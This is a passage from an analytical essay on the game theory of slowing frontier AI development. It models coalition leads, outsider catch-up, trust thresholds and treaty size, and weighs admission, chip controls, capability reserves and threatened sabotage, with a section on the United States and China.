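The gentler slowdowns last longer than a full stop, but they delay the frontier by no more. In twenty-four months at half speed, the coalition makes twelve months of full-speed progress, so the delay is twelve months. The coalition's lead over a full-speed outsider therefore fixes the total delay available, and the coalition can only choose when to use it. It may gain more by waiting until its systems are dangerous enough for extra months of safety work to matter most, but by then theft or a rival's discovery may have used up the lead.

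The outsider's speed can also change. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower has less and less to learn from the leader and closes a six-month gap at only about half speed on average. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model. If the leader stopped completely while AI systems took over the outsider's research and tripled its speed, the outsider would erase a twelve-month lead in four months.

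### Whether the leader gains by slowing down

A coalition that wants safety for its own sake may be glad to use its lead this way. A leader that cares only about profit has to weigh the safer months against the advantage it gives up. Fudenberg and Koh analyze this choice for a leader whose rival races whatever happens. They use the same growth and discount rates as in the earlier pacing example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, at which racing and pacing are both equilibria.

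The leader starts on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety progress, 0.5, its rival catches up after 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 units of time, and the leader then races too. In units of its initial profit rate, it earns 0.150 during the slowdown and 0.189 afterwards, or 0.3396 in total. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races.

The leader's payoffs from racing and slowing down differ by only 1.5%, so a modest chance of cooperation can reverse its decision. If the outsider adopts the common pace once it catches up, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader. The leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the outsider will adopt that pace. With a lead of 0.2, the chance must be at least 48%, because the leader gives up its advantage for longer before it learns what the outsider will do. With a constant hazard and a lead above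 about 0.29, the leader races even if it is certain the outsider would eventually cooperate.

The leader can't easily judge this chance from the outsider's conduct, because a firm that follows the pacing strategy also races while it is behind. A follower that stays close even makes the leader more willing to wait. Racing while behind is therefore weak evidence that an outsider would refuse to slow down later.

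If the danger is above the upper cutoff, which is 1 in this example, the leader does better by slowing down than by racing, even with no hope of cooperation. At a hazard of 1.2, slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.322 and racing is worth 0.313. A larger lead now makes slowing down more attractive, raising its value to 0.330 when the lead is 0.3. The leader returns to full speed once the rival is level, because the rival then sets the frontier and holding back no longer reduces the danger. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in their "subversion" world, where the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

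### When the outsider may never stop

A leader rarely knows whether its rival is a permanent racer. *Racing to Ruin* models a rival that is either a permanent racer or reasonable, meaning that it prefers to stop if the other firm stops. The paper shows how much trust a firm needs before it stops for good when news of a stop travels slowly.

In the paper's example, a firm beside a permanent racer gets 1.18 by racing too and 0.74 by stopping, so stopping costs it 0.44. Let ℓ be the odds that the rival is reasonable, meaning the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't. Stopping is worth the risk when

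ℓ × (gain if the rival is reasonable) ≥ 0.44.

The gain depends on how the firms try to stop. They can stop together on a known date, but then each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Or one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. The table compares these two approaches for firms that think there is about an 8% chance that their rival is reasonable (odds of 0.09). At those odds, the gain has to be at least 4.84.

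| Average delay before the news arrives | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing | Result at 8% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.88 | 1.01 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 3.13 | 3.50 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.09 | Stopping first pays, so two reasonable firms no longer race forever with certainty |

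When news is slow, waiting for proof that the other has stopped means a long period of danger, so reasonable firms may as well stop on the agreed date. Cutting the delay from 4 to 1 makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first. But the news is still too slow for either to risk stopping first, so neither stops. At a delay of 0.5, a firm that stops first is exposed for such a short time that the risk is worth taking.

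These two conditions set the boundaries between low, intermediate and high trust. With an average delay of 4, trust is low if a firm thinks there is less than about a 7% chance that its rival is reasonable. Trust is high enough for the firm to benefit from stopping first only if that chance is above 30%. As monitoring improves, the first boundary rises and the second falls, until the intermediate zone disappears at an average delay of about 1.1.

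High trust doesn't guarantee restraint, especially just above the boundary. In the last row of the table, the proven upper limit on the chance that two reasonable firms race forever is still 90%, and even instant news lowers it only to 30% at the same level of trust.

The boundaries are this low because the firms are patient. If the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1 and news takes 1 unit on average, the first boundary is 39% and the second is 74%. Firms under pressure for quick returns therefore need much more trust in an outsider. Members of an agreement could reduce the harm from half-improved monitoring by posting a deposit that they lose if they continue past the agreed date, since waiting for proof would then cost them the deposit.

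### Why self-enforcing treaties tend to be small or shallow

Environmental treaties face the same problem, because no court can force a country to join one. Barrett's earlier paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies agreements in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett finds that such an agreement can attract many countries only when full cooperation would leave them little better off than acting alone.

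A simplified example shows why. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its pollution. A country that cuts loses 3.5, but its cut gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. No country would cut alone. If four agree to cut together, each gains 4 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of them will leave, because the other three would then lose more than they gained and stop cutting, and the country that left would end up with nothing. But a fifth country won't join, because it gets 4 by staying out and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining. The agreement stays at four members, although each country would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

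Increasing the benefit of each cut makes the agreement smaller. If each cut brings every country a benefit of 2, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, and a third country would again prefer to stay out. The countries now forgo the payoff of 16.5 that each would get from full cooperation. A treaty can attract more members by asking less of each, since leaving then saves them less, but such a treaty does little about the problem.

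A small membership is less of a concern for AI, because few countries or companies can develop the most advanced systems. An agreement among two to five of them might include everyone who matters. But leaving one out can be much worse than in a pollution agreement, where members' cuts do some good even if other countries refuse to make them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so the members' restraint no longer protects anyone once an outsider has passed them.

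A developer that stays outside an AI agreement also has more to gain than a country that benefits from other countries' clean air, because it gains ground on its competitors while they hold back. *Racing to Ruin* conjectures another reason to stay out. If every developer near the frontier adds to the danger, one that stops makes racing safer for the rest, so they may race for longer.

Members of an AI agreement, unlike those of a climate treaty, can withhold its benefits from outsiders. They can deny chips, models or a share of the profits to a developer that stays out. In Barrett's example, the outsider gets the same 4 as everyone else. If members could withhold 3 of that, the fifth country would get 1 outside and 1.5 inside, so it would join. How far an AI agreement can grow therefore depends largely on how much outsiders need from its members.

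### Four ways to deal with an outsider

A coalition can try to bring the outsider in, slow it down, stay safely ahead of it, or threaten to wreck its project.

#### Admission with a share

An outsider will join if its share of the gains is worth more than its chance of winning an open race. In the earlier example, the prize is 100, a disaster costs each side 50, and an agreement raises the chance of safety from 80% to 95%. An outsider with a 20% chance of winning expects 6 from the race, so a share of about 9% is enough. If the coalition slows down first and lets the outsider's chance rise to 40%, the outsider expects 22 from the race and needs a share of 26%. A coalition that plans to offer admission should therefore do so while its lead is large.

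*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, offers technology as well as income to a rival. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise its principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their notes on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. The two governments would forbid rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Data centres that train frontier models would publish the models' architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach comparable capabilities.

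A country that expects to lose the race would gain a lot by joining on these terms. But the members would give up the lead that lets them slow down safely, so they would be very vulnerable if the new member later left. Generous terms also encourage others to hold out for a better offer. Friedman criticises the claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" because it assumes away the political conflicts.

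#### Denial of chips

Export controls on chips lower v, the outsider's speed. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has tightened and loosened the rules several times. The table shows how long a twelve-month lead lasts at different outsider speeds.

| Outsider's speed | Coalition stops completely | Coalition develops at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
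| 0.75 | 16 months | 48 months |
| 0.6 | 20 months | 120 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | No limit |

Chip controls therefore help a coalition that slows down much more than one that stops. Cutting the outsider's speed by a quarter adds four months to the time available under a full stop but doubles the time available at half speed.

Controls that slow an outside rival do less to persuade a profit-seeking leader to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival's progress reduces the leader's payoff by the same amount whether the leader races or paces, so slowing the rival does not change the upper cutoff. If controls hold the outsider to half speed, it can never catch a leader that keeps pace with safety. Yet at a hazard of 0.9, the leader gets 0.400 from pacing and 0.417 from racing, so it still races. A coalition would need some other reason to use the extra time the controls provide.

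The controls may also lose their effect. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, smuggle them in or find algorithms that need fewer, and the chips it already owns keep working. Denying it chips can even provoke the race that the controls are meant to prevent, because the outsider may take them as a sign that the coalition itself is racing. The coalition could weaken this impression, and give the outsider an incentive to join, by promising to lift the controls if the outsider accepts the same limits as the members.

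#### A reserve of capability

A coalition can keep part of its lead in reserve. If it wants to stay at least M months ahead, it can slow down for (G − M)/(v − a) months and then match the outsider's speed. With a twelve-month lead and a three-month reserve, it can develop at half speed for eighteen months, rather than the twenty-four it would have if it used the whole lead.

Spare computing power can serve the same purpose. If the members together can develop 1.5 times as fast as the outsider, they can regain three months of lead in six months. They can therefore let the gap shrink further, provided they notice the outsider's progress and restart quickly. This works best if the members have agreed in advance to pool their efforts when an outsider comes too close.

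The reserve creates its own risks. An outsider can't easily tell whether idle data centres and unreleased models are insurance or preparation for a sprint, so it may speed up. A member could also use its part of the reserve to break away from the coalition. Once the lead has shrunk to three months, the coalition has to match the outsider's speed, however dangerous that has become.

#### Threatened sabotage

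A coalition could also threaten to disable an outsider's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes countries holding back one another's AI development this way, and suggests that this situation may arise by default. The best-known version is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the supply of chips. If the threat is believable, they may never have to carry it out.

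A threat to sabotage an outsider's project can deter it from racing even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose the outsider gets 5 by racing alone, 3 by holding back and 0 if sabotage ruins its project. Racing is then no better than holding back if sabotage has at least a 40% chance of success. But the coalition must also be willing to carry out the threat. If the coalition gets 0 when it lets the outsider win, 3 when sabotage works and −20 when sabotage leads to war, it should act only if the chance of war is below about 13%. If the outsider thinks the coalition puts the chance of war above that, it has no reason to believe the threat.

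*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says this deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. As precedents, it lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These cases show that states do attack dangerous projects. But they are weak evidence that the United States or China would dare to attack the other, because none of the targets was a superpower with a large nuclear arsenal.

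Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study because it might hold back the most advanced systems for a time, but they doubt it can last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually a developer might not need a large data centre that others could find and attack. Better security could also make the threat more dangerous. If it blocked cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them because it wrongly believed a data centre was training the most advanced system. Both sides would also have to understand the threat, and a government that doubted its rival's resolve could start a war by testing it.

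Plan A tries to make the threat reliable by placing data centres where the other side can destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations, although they have their own interests. Vulnerable data centres might also invite a first strike or a seizure. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because some weapons would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, but a government that expected to lose its data centres in a false alarm would have a reason to act first.

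### The United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not cover China's developers. An American law could bind every American developer, including those that refused to sign, but it could not control how fast AI is developed in China. The value of such an agreement therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the American companies are.

If Chinese models are only a few months behind, as the evidence on released models suggests, an American slowdown can't last long. With a three-month lead over a rival working at full speed, American companies could stop for three months or work at half speed for six before the rival caught up. A six-month lead would double those times. If every leading American company matched the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, they would use up half of a three-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one. That leaves room for a few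 such delays at critical moments, but not for a long period of restraint.

Plan A's ten-year delay is far longer than a six-month lead would normally allow. For that lead to last ten years while the United States develops at half speed, China could develop at no more than 55% of full speed. Chip controls are unlikely to be that precise or to last that long, so the plan needs China as a partner. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. Semafor, a news site, reports that supporters of faster AI development have already dismissed the plan's premise that unchecked superintelligence would destroy humanity. A government that agreed with them would see little reason to join.

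It is uncertain whether China would race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available investment evidence showed China racing to AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued the opposite, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence and its planned investment of more than $53 billion. A company's roadmap is better evidence of commercial ambition than of government policy. Both pieces of evidence are at least a year old and describe what China was doing while it was behind, so they can't settle what it would do if the United States offered to slow down with it.

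In September 2026, after President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks don't limit how fast either country develops AI, and a government that intends to race also has reason to take part in them. But they could help in two of the situations described above. A working incident channel would make it less likely that a false alarm leads to sabotage or a strike. And if each government is reasonable but doubts that the other is, even a small rise in trust could make a joint slowdown possible, particularly if the talks settle on a date and a limit that both can check.

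While American developers are ahead, they can offer China technology, chips and a share of the gains in return for developing AI at a common pace. If they first use up their lead by slowing down alone, they will have less to offer and China will have less reason to accept the deal.
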